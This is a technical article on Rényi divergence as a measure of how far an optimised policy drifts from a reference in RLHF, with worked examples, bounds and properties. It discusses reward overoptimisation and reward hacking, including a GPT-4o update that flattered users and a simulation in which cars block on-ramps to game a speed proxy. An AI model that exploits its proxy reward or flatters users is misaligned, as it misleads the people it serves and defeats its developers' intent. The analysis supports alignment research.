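# Rényi divergence as a measure of distributional shift in alignment theory

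## Why departure from a reference distribution has to be measured

Rényi divergences, introduced by Alfréd Rényi in 1961, are a family of measures of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Each has an order, a number that sets how much weight it gives to outcomes that have become far more likely. In alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, researchers use them to compare P, the distribution of a model's behaviour after optimisation, with Q, the reference distribution, which describes the behaviour of an earlier or more familiar system. Researchers limit the divergence of P from Q because they learned most of what they know about the system, including whether it is safe, by observing Q.

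### Proxy reward and true reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompt as the situation and the whole response as the action. The reference Q is usually a model already trained to follow instructions, though Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

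Developers then train the policy to get higher reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and that model's score is used as the reward. This score is a proxy reward for the true reward, which is roughly how good the response really is and which nobody can compute directly.

In a shipped product, the reward used in training can differ from the quality it is meant to measure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model whose training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the early assessment that the clicks probably amplified the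 problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Before launch, the update had done well in most of the company's offline evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines overoptimisation as the regime in which increasing proxy reward strictly decreases true reward. Lambert points out that this differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised model gets better at the proxy even on new prompts, but its true reward falls as it does so.

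Human judgements are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a proxy reward model on data labelled by the gold model, then optimised a policy against the proxy. The gold score rose at first and later fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Because the gold model is only a substitute for human judgement, the experiment is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for where the peak would lie with real people.

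A traffic simulation in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows why the peak exists. It places a few autonomous cars among human drivers on a highway. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving the two go together, since higher speeds mean shorter commutes. Optimising average speed led the cars to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic flowing freely but left cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. True reward fell from about −2,300 under a policy modelled on human driving to about −57,000. Ordinary driving data could not have exposed the flaw, because human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp. Since average speed was a good proxy under Q but a terrible one under P, any claim that a proxy is good needs to specify the distribution.

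### The density ratio

The object that connects the two distributions is the density ratio, w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), which is how many times more likely the outcome x is under P than under Q. For any quantity f that depends on the outcome, multiplying and dividing by Q(x) gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f] = \sum_x P(x) f(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,f(x) = \mathbb{E}_Q[w f],$$

provided Q gives some probability to everything that P does. Here f could be the true reward, or a function equal to 1 when the output is harmful and 0 otherwise. Either way, the average under the new behaviour is an average under the old behaviour with each outcome reweighted by w.

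Setting f to 1 everywhere shows that w always averages to exactly 1 under Q. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f] - \mathbb{E}_Q[f] = \mathrm{Cov}_Q(w, f),$$

so optimisation changes the true reward by the covariance, under Q, between the true reward and the density ratio. Optimisation makes w large where the proxy is high. If the proxy tracks the truth across the bulk of Q and fails in some rare corner, the covariance stays positive for a while, and it turns negative once w in that corner is large enough to outweigh the rest.

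As an example, suppose each of a model's responses is ordinary, good, or an exploit, meaning a response that scores very highly on the proxy but that people would not want at all.

| Outcome | Q | P | w = P/Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Good | 0.099 | 0.4 | 4.04 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 0.1 | 100 |

Optimisation has roughly quadrupled the good responses and has also made the exploit, once a one-in-a-thousand event, happen one time in ten.

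Ratios like these turn up in practice. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal tic in its models to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which scored metaphors about creatures too highly. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, ratios of 2.75 and 1.52. (These compare live traffic before and after a release, when the prompts may have shifted too, so they only approximate w.)

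### The RLHF objective

The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving. Write r̂ for the proxy reward and D for some divergence. RLHF then looks for the P that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r] - \beta\, D(P \,\|\, Q),$$

where β, a positive number, is the price of one unit of divergence. With a language model there is one such P and Q for each prompt, and the objective averages over prompts. The usual choice of D is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which is the average under P of the logarithm of the density ratio:

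$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_P[\log w].$$

Lambert describes KL divergence as the choice in most RLHF implementations as of 2026. Part of its appeal is convenience, since one can estimate it by sampling a response from the new model, computing its log-probability under both the new model and the reference model, and subtracting. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the version that developers often use, which subtracts token by token and adds the reward score once, at the end of the response.

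The KL version has a simple solution, in which w(x) is proportional to exp(r̂(x)/β). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the reference towards high-reward responses. The P in the table is the solution if the proxy scores a good response about 1.98β above an ordinary one and the exploit about 5.19β above an ordinary one. The policy in the example can therefore be optimal under the KL penalty and still make the exploit more likely than it was under the reference.

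A penalty differs from a hard constraint, which sets a budget that D(P‖Q) may not exceed, whatever the reward. The two are closely related, though. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) calls the penalty a "soft constraint", and *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) starts from a KL budget and derives a KL penalty using Lagrange multipliers. For a given reward function, each budget tight enough to matter corresponds to some β. But this correspondence changes with the reward function, which may itself be wrong.

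If an error in the reward model doubles the exploit's score lead over an ordinary response, from 5.19β to 10.39β, and β stays the same, the best policy under the penalty produces the exploit 95 percent of the time. A hard limit set at the KL divergence of the original P would cap the exploit at about 17 percent, however high its score. Theorems about safety therefore tend to assume a bound on the divergence, while training code mostly contains a penalty, so anyone applying a theorem to the code has to measure the divergence that training produced.

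Aouad and colleagues tie the appropriate size of the KL budget to the amount of preference data. In their model, the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution, and the achievable gain in true reward grows like the square root of the smaller of the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A larger budget than the data support adds no gain and risks overoptimisation. Because of the logarithm, doubling the useful budget requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and it explained 97 to 99 percent of the variance.

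The size of P's departure from Q is informative even when training does not penalise it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control "a last-resort hedge", on the grounds that maximising a flawed proxy over a smaller region is still maximising a flawed proxy, and it cites recent large training runs that succeeded without any KL term. The paper is right that a divergence limit does not repair the reward, but P still moves away from Q when the penalty is dropped. Lambert reports an experiment by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), who fine-tuned models by several methods and found that the KL divergence between the initial and the trained policy (taken in the opposite direction, with the initial policy first) predicted how much old ability the model lost, with an R² of 0.96.

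### Small shift or large shift

How far P in the table has moved from Q depends on how the shift is measured. Nine in ten responses are still ordinary or good, so the change looks modest by that count. Averaging the logarithm of w under P, as KL does, and converting back to a ratio gives about 2.1, so by this measure a typical response from P is about twice as likely as it was under Q. Averaging w itself under P gives about 11.9, and the largest value of w is 100. Huang and colleagues use the average of w under P to measure coverage, the extent to which data drawn from Q provide information about outcomes that are more likely under P.

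All of these numbers summarise the same three ratios, and different divergences are essentially different ways of averaging w. The logarithm in KL flattens large ratios, so an outcome that has become a hundred times more likely counts only a few times as much as one that has become four times more likely. The chi-squared divergence, the main rival to KL in this literature, averages the ratio itself. Laidlaw and colleagues note that as log w increases, the KL penalty on an outcome rises linearly and the chi-squared penalty rises exponentially. The order of a Rényi divergence sets how much weight large ratios get, and at the upper limit the divergence depends only on the largest ratio.

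Which summary is appropriate depends on how bad the rare outcome is. Let an ordinary response be worth 0 and a good one worth 1. If the exploit is worth −1, moving from Q to P raises the average true reward from 0.098 to 0.3. If the exploit is worth −10, the same move lowers the average from 0.089 to −0.6. The move breaks even when the exploit is worth about −3. An average that flattens large ratios loses little when the worst outcome is a clumsy paragraph, but when it is a catastrophe, the exploit's probability ratio of 100 matters most, and an average near 2 hides it.

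The goblins were harmless, but they are an example of the same concealment in a real system. When OpenAI looked again after the release of GPT-5.4, the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. By those figures, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. An average over all traffic would have largely hidden that difference.

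### The assumption of a safe reference

Every method that limits departure from Q relies on Q rarely producing harm, because a bound on the density ratio of P to Q limits P's harm only relative to Q's. If the ratio never exceeds 100 and Q produces harm once in a thousand responses, P produces harm at most once in ten. But if Q produces harm once in five responses, so does a policy identical to Q, even though its divergence from Q is zero.

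Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, assume only that people trust the reference to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue; it may be mediocre or foolish in other respects. However, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) observes that keeping a policy close to a weak reference limits how good the final policy can become, while a looser constraint lets it exploit the proxy's errors again.

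People also stay near Q when it generated the training data, because the learned preferences are most accurate near it. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) mentions both this motive and the possibility that the reference is a known safe policy. The first motive can easily apply without the second. For example, a model fresh from pretraining on internet text can be the source of all the comparison data without anyone vouching for its conduct.

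Another gap appears when Q is an imitation, because developers may trust the human demonstrators but can only compute with a model that predicts them. Cohen and colleagues point out that a careful predictor in an unfamiliar situation has to leave some probability on actions the humans would never take, because it has not seen enough to rule them out. The 0.001 in the table could come entirely from this uncertainty, even if the humans would never use the exploit. If so, the exploit's density ratio would be 100 relative to the model but infinite relative to the humans, because their probability of using it is zero.

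## Rényi divergence: definition, special orders and properties

A Rényi divergence condenses all the density ratios between P and Q into one number. For any order α above 0 other than 1,

$$D_\alpha(P\|Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_x P(x)^\alpha Q(x)^{1-\alpha} = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_Q[w^\alpha] = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_P[w^{\alpha-1}].$$

The three forms agree because P(x) = w(x)Q(x). For continuous outcomes, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

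The last form is the easiest to interpret. Exponentiating it gives

$$e^{D_\alpha} = \left(\mathbb{E}_P[w^{\alpha-1}]\right)^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

which is a power mean of the density ratio over outcomes drawn from P, with exponent α − 1. A power mean with exponent 1 is the ordinary average. As the exponent approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as the exponent grows it approaches the maximum. So raising the order moves the average towards the largest ratios.

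### Where the formula comes from

There are many ways to average ratios, and the reason for singling out this family goes back to Rényi, in *On Measures of Entropy and Information*. He wrote down the properties that a measure of the information gained when one distribution replaces another ought to have, then worked out which formulas have them. (He used base-2 logarithms and wrote Q for the new distribution, so his formulas look reversed next to later ones.)

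One of his postulates is additivity: for two independent experiments, the information in the pair is the sum of the information in each. Another concerns assembling a whole from parts. The value for the whole must be an average of the values for the parts, weighted by their new probabilities, but the average need not be the arithmetic one. It may apply some increasing function g to the values, average the results and then undo g. The remaining postulates are modest. Relabelling the outcomes changes nothing, the value is not negative if no probability falls and not positive if none rises, and an outcome that goes from probability 1/2 to probability 1 counts as one bit. (Rényi allowed distributions that sum to less than one, so a single outcome can count as a part.)

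Additivity, the sign rule and the choice of unit together force the value for a single outcome to be log w. The value for the whole distribution is then

$$g^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}_P[g(\log w)]\big).$$

Additivity restricts g. Pairing every outcome with an independent event whose log ratio is y adds y to every value, so it must also add y to the average. Rényi proved that only linear and exponential functions g meet this requirement. A linear g gives the average of log w, which is the KL divergence. An exponential g, proportional to exp((α − 1)t) up to an additive constant, gives the Rényi divergence of order α. The postulates alone also allow negative orders, which Rényi excluded with a further continuity condition.

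The factor 1/(α − 1) puts the orders on a common scale. Suppose a developer makes a model regenerate each response until it passes a filter, and the filter accepts a tenth of the responses that Q produces. P is then Q conditioned on acceptance, so w is 10 on every accepted response and 0 on the rest. Every power mean of a constant 10 is 10, so the divergence is ln 10, about 2.30, at every order. More generally, conditioning Q on an event A gives a divergence of −ln Q(A) at every order, as van Erven and Harremoës (2012) show in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, the main modern reference on the subject. They also show that, as long as the values are finite, the divergence is the same at every order only when P is Q conditioned on an event.

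### The special orders

In the example from the previous section, P assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the ordinary response, the good response and the exploit, while Q assigns them 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001. The ratios P/Q are 0.56, 4.04 and 100. Five orders of the Rényi divergence have their own simple formulas.

| Order | Formula | Value in the example (nats) | As a ratio, exp(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
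| 0 | −ln Q(P > 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | −2 ln Σ √(PQ) | 0.26 | 1.29 |
| 1 | average of ln w under P | 0.73 | 2.07 |
| 2 | ln(1 + χ²) | 2.48 | 11.9 |
| ∞ | ln of the largest w | 4.61 | 100 |

**Order zero.** As α falls to 0, w^α tends to 1 for every outcome P can produce and is 0 for every other outcome. Its average under Q therefore tends to the probability, under Q, of the outcomes P can produce, and the divergence tends to −ln of that probability. The value in the table is 0 because P can still produce all three responses. If P never produced ordinary responses, the value would be −ln 0.1, or 2.30. Order zero therefore detects behaviour that has disappeared, but not other changes in frequency. Putting α = 0 directly into Rényi's formula gives zero for every pair of distributions, so van Erven and Harremoës use the limit instead.

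**Order one-half.** Here both probabilities enter through their square roots. The sum Σ√(PQ), the Bhattacharyya coefficient, is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they share no outcomes. It is 0.880 in the example, and −2 ln 0.880 is 0.26. A closely related quantity is the squared Hellinger distance, Σ(√P − √Q)², which equals twice the coefficient's shortfall from 1, or 0.24. So

$$D_{1/2}(P\|Q) = -2\ln\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Hel}^2(P,Q)\right).$$

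**Order one.** The formula breaks down at α = 1, where it becomes 0/0, so the definition again uses a limit. Writing ε for α − 1, a small ε gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[w^{\varepsilon}] = \mathbb{E}_P[e^{\varepsilon \ln w}] \approx 1 + \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ln w].$$

The logarithm of the right-hand side is about ε times the average of ln w, so dividing by ε leaves the KL divergence. Van Erven and Harremoës take this limit from below because it can fail from above, as a later example shows.

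**At order two**, the divergence is ln E_Q[w²]. Since w averages to 1 under Q, E_Q[w²] is 1 plus the variance of w, and that variance is the chi-squared divergence, χ². In the example, χ² is 10.9, so the order-two divergence is ln 11.9. Rényi noticed that order two is sometimes easier to handle in proofs than order one.

**Order infinity.** Let x* be the outcome with the largest ratio. The average of w^(α−1) under P is at most w(x*)^(α−1), and at least the contribution of x* alone, which is P(x*)·w(x*)^(α−1). Taking logarithms and dividing by α − 1 gives, for α above 1,

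$$\ln w(x^*) - \frac{\ln(1/P(x^*))}{\alpha-1} \;\le\; D_\alpha(P\|Q) \;\le\; \ln w(x^*).$$

As α grows the two ends meet at ln w(x*). In the example P(x*) is 0.1, so the gap is at most 2.30/(α − 1), and by order ten the divergence has already reached 4.35. (With infinitely many outcomes there may be no largest ratio, and the definition uses the smallest upper bound on w that holds with probability one under P.)

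How much each outcome contributes to the divergence depends on the order. At order infinity, the exploit alone determines the value. At order two, the exploit contributes 10 of the 11.9 inside the logarithm, the good response 1.6 and the ordinary response 0.3. In the KL divergence, which is order one, the good response contributes 0.56, the exploit 0.46 and the ordinary response −0.29. At order one-half, no outcome dominates. The good response contributes 0.10 to the squared Hellinger distance, the exploit 0.08 and the ordinary response 0.06.

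Splitting the total like this is a little arbitrary at the lower orders, because some terms are negative and the sum can be written in more than one way. A cleaner test is to change the exploit's probability under Q and compare the totals. Suppose Q assigned the exploit a probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, with the difference going to ordinary responses and P unchanged. The exploit's log ratio rises by ln 1000, or 6.9. The order-infinity divergence rises by the full 6.9, to 11.51, and the order-two divergence by nearly as much, to 9.21. KL rises by only a tenth of that amount, to 1.42, because P produces the exploit a tenth of the time. The order-one-half divergence rises only from 0.26 to 0.28.

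### Growth with the order

The values in the table increase from top to bottom, and they do so for any pair of distributions: D_α never decreases as α increases. For two orders α < β, both above 1, the proof takes one application of Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of a curved function to the function of the average. Let r = (α − 1)/(β − 1), which lies between 0 and 1. Then w^(α−1) is the r-th power of w^(β−1), and since the r-th power is a concave function,

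$$\mathbb{E}_P[w^{\alpha-1}] \le \left(\mathbb{E}_P[w^{\beta-1}]\right)^{r}.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by α − 1 gives D_α ≤ D_β. If α is below 1, the power function is convex, which reverses Jensen's inequality, but dividing by the negative number α − 1 reverses it again. The results for orders 0, 1 and infinity follow by taking limits.

Rényi divergence is never negative, because D_0 is minus the logarithm of a probability and the divergence does not decrease as the order increases. For orders above 0, it is zero only when P and Q are identical, but D_0 is zero whenever P gives positive probability to every outcome that Q does.

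Growth also means that a limit on one order imposes the same limit on every lower order. Adding the fact that ln t is never more than t − 1, van Erven and Harremoës obtain the chain

$$\mathrm{Hel}^2 \le D_{1/2} \le D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le D_2 \le \chi^2,$$

which reads 0.24, 0.26, 0.73, 2.48, 10.9 in the example. So anyone who has limited the chi-squared divergence has limited KL as well.

A small KL divergence, however, gives no general bound on the divergence of any order above one. Suppose the exploit has probability one in a billion under Q and one in a thousand under P, and all other outcomes are grouped into one. The KL divergence is 0.013, which would be negligible in almost any training run. But the order-two divergence is 6.91 and the order-infinity divergence is 13.8, because the exploit is a million times more likely under P than under Q.

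Below order one the situation is different. For 0 < α ≤ β < 1, van Erven and Harremoës prove that

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\beta)}{\beta(1-\alpha)}\,D_\beta \;\le\; D_\alpha \;\le\; D_\beta.$$

Rényi divergences of orders strictly between 0 and 1 differ from one another by at most a constant factor, so if one of them shrinks to zero, they all do. For instance, D_{1/2} is always at least a ninth of D_{0.9}. The choice of order matters far more from 1 upwards, which is the range the alignment proposals use.

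### Data processing

Suppose an evaluator records only part of each response, such as whether it was harmful. The data processing inequality guarantees that the divergence between the records is no larger than the divergence between the responses. It holds at every order, and for any way of turning an outcome X into a record Y, including a random one, so long as the same procedure applies to both distributions:

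$$D_\alpha(P_Y\|Q_Y) \le D_\alpha(P_X\|Q_X).$$

The simplest case is merging several outcomes into one. The merged outcome's density ratio is the average of the original ratios, weighted by Q. For α above 1, raising an average to the power α gives at most the average of the α-th powers, so merging cannot increase E_Q[w^α] or the divergence. For α between 0 and 1, merging cannot decrease E_Q[w^α], but the divergence still cannot increase because the factor 1/(α − 1) is negative. The same result holds for random procedures. Generating Y from X in the same way under both distributions leaves the ratio for the pair (X, Y) equal to the ratio for X, so the pair has the same divergence as X. Discarding X then merges all pairs with the same Y, which cannot increase the divergence.

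How much the divergence falls depends on which outcomes are merged. If the evaluator cannot tell exploits from ordinary responses and records only "good" or "not good", the order-two divergence in the example drops from 2.48 to 0.70 and the order-infinity divergence from 4.61 to 1.40. If the evaluator records only "exploit" or "not exploit", the order-two divergence drops slightly, to 2.38, and the order-infinity divergence stays at 4.61, while KL drops from 0.73 to 0.37.

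The data processing inequality is useful for safety because a bound on the divergence between whole responses also applies to any property of them, including properties nobody has thought to measure. But the divergence between coarse labels of the responses is only a lower bound on the divergence between the responses themselves, so a small value doesn't rule out a large shift. Van Erven and Harremoës show that the full divergence is the supremum of the divergences obtained by sorting outcomes into finitely many groups. Some grouping therefore comes arbitrarily close to it, but the evaluator would need to know which one.

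Rényi originally applied the same idea to Markov chains, which move at random between states with fixed probabilities. Each step leaves the chain's stationary distribution Q unchanged. It processes the current distribution P in the same way as Q, so the divergence of P from Q cannot increase. Rényi used this to prove that P converges to Q when the chain has finitely many states and every transition has positive probability. His proof used the KL divergence, but he remarked that any positive order would have worked.

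### Additivity

If P and Q each describe a series of independent draws, the density ratio of the whole series is the product of the separate ratios. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, and the logarithm turns that into a sum:

$$D_\alpha(P_1\times\cdots\times P_n\,\|\,Q_1\times\cdots\times Q_n) = \sum_{i=1}^n D_\alpha(P_i\|Q_i).$$

Ten independent responses from the example therefore have a KL divergence of 7.3, an order-two divergence of 24.8 and an order-infinity divergence of 46.1. The chi-squared divergence is not additive, because 1 + χ² multiplies across independent responses, and for these ten χ² is about 57 billion. This is the variance of w over the ten responses, but a logarithmic measure is easier to use when setting a divergence budget.

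Each token in a response depends on the tokens before it, and for such dependent sequences only KL divergence splits exactly into a sum of average per-step divergences.

### Direction and the swap rule

Divergences usually depend on which distribution comes first, although people sometimes call them distances. In the example, D_1(P‖Q), D_2(P‖Q) and D_∞(P‖Q) are 0.73, 2.48 and 4.61, but reversing P and Q gives 0.39, 0.50 and 0.59. The exploit has practically no influence on the reversed values because its ratio Q/P is 0.01. The largest Q/P is for ordinary responses, which used to be 1.8 times as common. In general, D(P‖Q) is large when the new policy does things that the old one rarely did, and D(Q‖P) is large when the new policy has stopped doing things that the old one did often. The forgetting experiment of Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal used D(Q‖P), which makes sense for a study of lost abilities,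 but a limit meant to prevent new kinds of misbehaviour needs D(P‖Q).

For orders strictly between 0 and 1 the two directions are linked by what van Erven and Harremoës call skew symmetry:

$$D_\alpha(P\|Q) = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,D_{1-\alpha}(Q\|P).$$

The sum inside the logarithm, Σ P^α Q^(1−α), stays the same when P and Q change places and α changes to 1 − α, so D_α(P‖Q) = [α/(1−α)]·D_(1−α)(Q‖P) for 0 < α < 1. The divergence is symmetric only at order one-half, where the factor α/(1−α) is 1. Near order zero, D_α(P‖Q) ≈ α·D_KL(Q‖P), which is essentially a scaled-down KL divergence in the reverse direction and is similarly insensitive to the exploit.

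### When the value is infinite

For orders of one and above, the divergence is infinite if P gives any probability to an outcome that has probability zero under Q. Below order one, it is infinite only if P and Q have no outcomes in common. If Q in the example gave the exploit probability zero and the 0.001 went to ordinary responses, the divergence of order one-half would still be 0.28.

The convention for dividing by zero matters in code. For α above 1, the form ln E_Q[w^α] is correct only when Q gives positive probability to every outcome that P does, because an average under Q leaves out outcomes with zero probability under Q. Van Erven and Harremoës give the example P = (1/2, 1/2) and Q = (1, 0). The average under Q is 2^(−α), which is finite, but the true divergence is infinite. A program that estimates the divergence from samples of Q would make the same error, because its samples would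 never include the second outcome.

With infinitely many outcomes, the divergence can be infinite even when Q is positive everywhere. Let Q be the standard normal distribution and let P have density exp(−2|x|). P is narrower than Q near the centre, but its tails shrink exponentially while those of Q shrink like exp(−x²/2), so w grows without limit in the tails. The KL divergence is only 0.17, but the Rényi divergence is infinite at every order above 1, even 1.0001, because w^α grows faster than the density of Q falls. This is the case in which the divergence does not converge to KL as α decreases to 1.

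### Gaussian distributions

Two normal distributions with the same variance show how the order works when the shift is smooth. Let Q have mean 0 and P have mean μ, both with variance σ². The density ratio is exp((μx − μ²/2)/σ²), and using the standard formula for the average of an exponential under a normal distribution,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[w^\alpha] = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\alpha-1)\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad D_\alpha(P\|Q) = \frac{\alpha\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

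The divergence is proportional to the order. A shift of one standard deviation has a KL divergence of 0.5, an order-two divergence of 1 and an order-ten divergence of 5. At order infinity, the divergence is infinite for any nonzero shift because w is unbounded. By additivity, the divergence for shifts along several independent coordinates is the sum of the divergences along each one.

When two Gaussians have different variances, their tails can again make the divergence infinite. Van Erven and Harremoës give the general formula for the divergence, which is finite at orders above one only if (1 − α)σ_P² + ασ_Q² is positive. If P has twice the variance of Q, the divergence is infinite at every order from 2 upwards. If P has 10 percent more variance, it is finite at orders below 11. A slightly more variable policy can therefore have an infinite divergence of high order even if its mean is unchanged.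 Gil, Alajaji and Linder derive closed forms for nineteen univariate families, and for multivariate Gaussian and Dirichlet distributions, in *Rényi Divergence Measures for Commonly Used Univariate Continuous Distributions*.

For small parameter changes, Rényi divergence is approximately proportional to its order in any sufficiently regular parametric model, not just Gaussians. Changing a parameter by a small amount δ gives a divergence of about αJδ²/2, where J is the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the distribution responds to the parameter. D_α is therefore about α times KL for any finite α, so changing the order only rescales the divergence. This proportionality can break down once the distribution has moved far enough for some outcomes to have large probability ratios.

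### f-divergences and the α-divergence

Much of the alignment literature uses f-divergences, a family that overlaps with the Rényi divergences only at order one, which is KL. An f-divergence is E_Q[f(w)] for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(w) = w ln w gives KL, and f(w) = (w − 1)² gives chi-squared. A Rényi divergence applies the logarithm after averaging, as the side-by-side definitions in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) show.

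At any fixed order, though, the two families carry the same information. The function f(w) = (w^α − 1)/(α − 1) gives a power divergence,

$$T_\alpha(P\|Q) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[w^\alpha]-1}{\alpha-1}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad D_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\big(1 + (\alpha-1)\,T_\alpha\big).$$

Each is an increasing function of the other. At order two, T_2 is the chi-squared divergence.

The α-divergence associated with the statistician Shun'ichi Amari is also of this type. In a common modern form it is T_α/α, without any logarithm. At order two it is half of chi-squared, which is 5.45 in the example, compared with a Rényi divergence of 2.48. As the order approaches zero, it tends to the KL divergence of Q from P, 0.39, while the Rényi divergence tends to zero. At order one, both equal the KL divergence of P from Q. Some writers call the Rényi divergence an α-divergence too, and Amari's index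 uses a different scale, with the two KL divergences at −1 and 1, so the surest way to tell the two families apart is to look for a logarithm outside the average.

A hard constraint on the Rényi divergence of order two is equivalent to a hard constraint on the chi-squared divergence, since D_2 ≤ B exactly when χ² ≤ e^B − 1. For example, a D_2 budget of 1 nat corresponds to a χ² budget of about 1.72. Both constraints allow the same set of policies, so the best policy is also the same. Theorems about chi-squared constraints therefore apply to Rényi constraints of order two once the budget is converted.

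D_α and T_α behave differently as penalties. If T_α rises by a small amount, D_α rises by that amount divided by E_Q[w^α], which is 1 when P equals Q and 11.9 at the example's P. With the same β, a Rényi penalty of order two is therefore as strict as a chi-squared penalty when the policy starts at Q, but about a twelfth as strict when the policy reaches P.

Under a Rényi penalty of order two, a slightly higher proxy score for an exploit can make the best policy jump from almost never using it to always using it. Suppose there are two outcomes, an exploit with probability 0.001 under Q and everything else, and β is 1. If the proxy scores the exploit 6.8 points above the rest, the best policy uses it only 0.44 percent of the time. If the lead is 7 points, the best policy uses it every time. A policy that always produces the exploit is Q conditioned on the exploit, so its Rényi divergence from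 Q is ln 1000, or 6.91, which is less than the 7 points gained. Under a chi-squared penalty with the same 7-point lead, the best policy uses the exploit 0.45 percent of the time.

The jump is possible because the Rényi divergence is not convex in P above order one, as van Erven and Harremoës show, whereas chi-squared is. The Rényi divergence does have a weaker property, quasi-convexity, at every order, which means that a mixture of two policies within a given divergence budget is also within that budget. This is enough to make hard Rényi constraints well behaved. With D_2 limited to 1 nat, the exploit in this example stays at or below about 4.2 percent, whether its lead is 7 points or 7,000.

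## What a bounded divergence guarantees

A limit on the divergence of P from Q is useful if it also limits something people care about, such as how often the new policy causes harm or how far its true reward can fall. Hölder's inequality provides such limits for orders above one, and the data processing inequality provides them for order one.

### Rare events

Let E be an event, for instance that a response is an exploit, and let 1_E equal 1 when E happens and 0 otherwise. Then P(E) is the average of w·1_E under Q. Hölder's inequality bounds the average of a product, and for α above 1 it gives

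$$P(E) = \mathbb{E}_Q[w\,1_E] \le \left(\mathbb{E}_Q[w^\alpha]\right)^{1/\alpha}\left(\mathbb{E}_Q\big[1_E^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}\big]\right)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

Any positive power of 1_E is just 1_E, so the last average is Q(E). By the definition of the divergence, the average of w^α is exp((α − 1)D_α). Therefore

$$P(E) \le \left(Q(E)\,e^{D_\alpha}\right)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

As α grows, the exponent approaches 1 and the bound becomes P(E) ≤ exp(D_∞)·Q(E), so moving from Q to P can multiply an event's probability by at most the largest density ratio. As α falls to 1, the exponent goes to 0 and the bound goes to 1, so Hölder's inequality gives no useful bound at order one.

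For KL, the argument starts by recording only whether E happened. Write p for P(E) and q for Q(E). By data processing, the divergence between the two yes/no records is at most the full KL divergence:

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q).$$

The left-hand side is p·ln(1/q), plus a term that is never negative, minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. That entropy is at most ln 2, so

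$$P(E) \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) + \ln 2}{\ln(1/Q(E))}.$$

In the running example, the exploit has probability 0.001 under Q and 0.1 under P. The KL divergence of 0.73 bounds the probability under P by 0.205, the order-two divergence of 2.48 bounds it by 0.109, and the order-infinity divergence of 4.61 bounds it by exactly 0.1. Replacing the coin's entropy with ln 2 loosens the KL bound. Solving the yes/no inequality numerically for p gives 0.171, the highest probability the exploit can have under a hard KL limit of 0.73. The substitution loosens the bound most when the divergence is small, so even if P and Q were identical, the simple formula would allow the exploit a probability of 0.1.

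The bounds differ much more for rarer events. The next table keeps the three divergences at their values in the example and changes only the event's probability under Q. (The three budgets are unequal, so the columns show how fast each bound falls, and don't rank the orders at a common budget.)

| Q(E) | KL bound | Order-two bound | Order-infinity bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 0.205 | 0.109 | 0.1 |
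| 1 in a million | 0.103 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.068 | 0.00011 | 0.0000001 |

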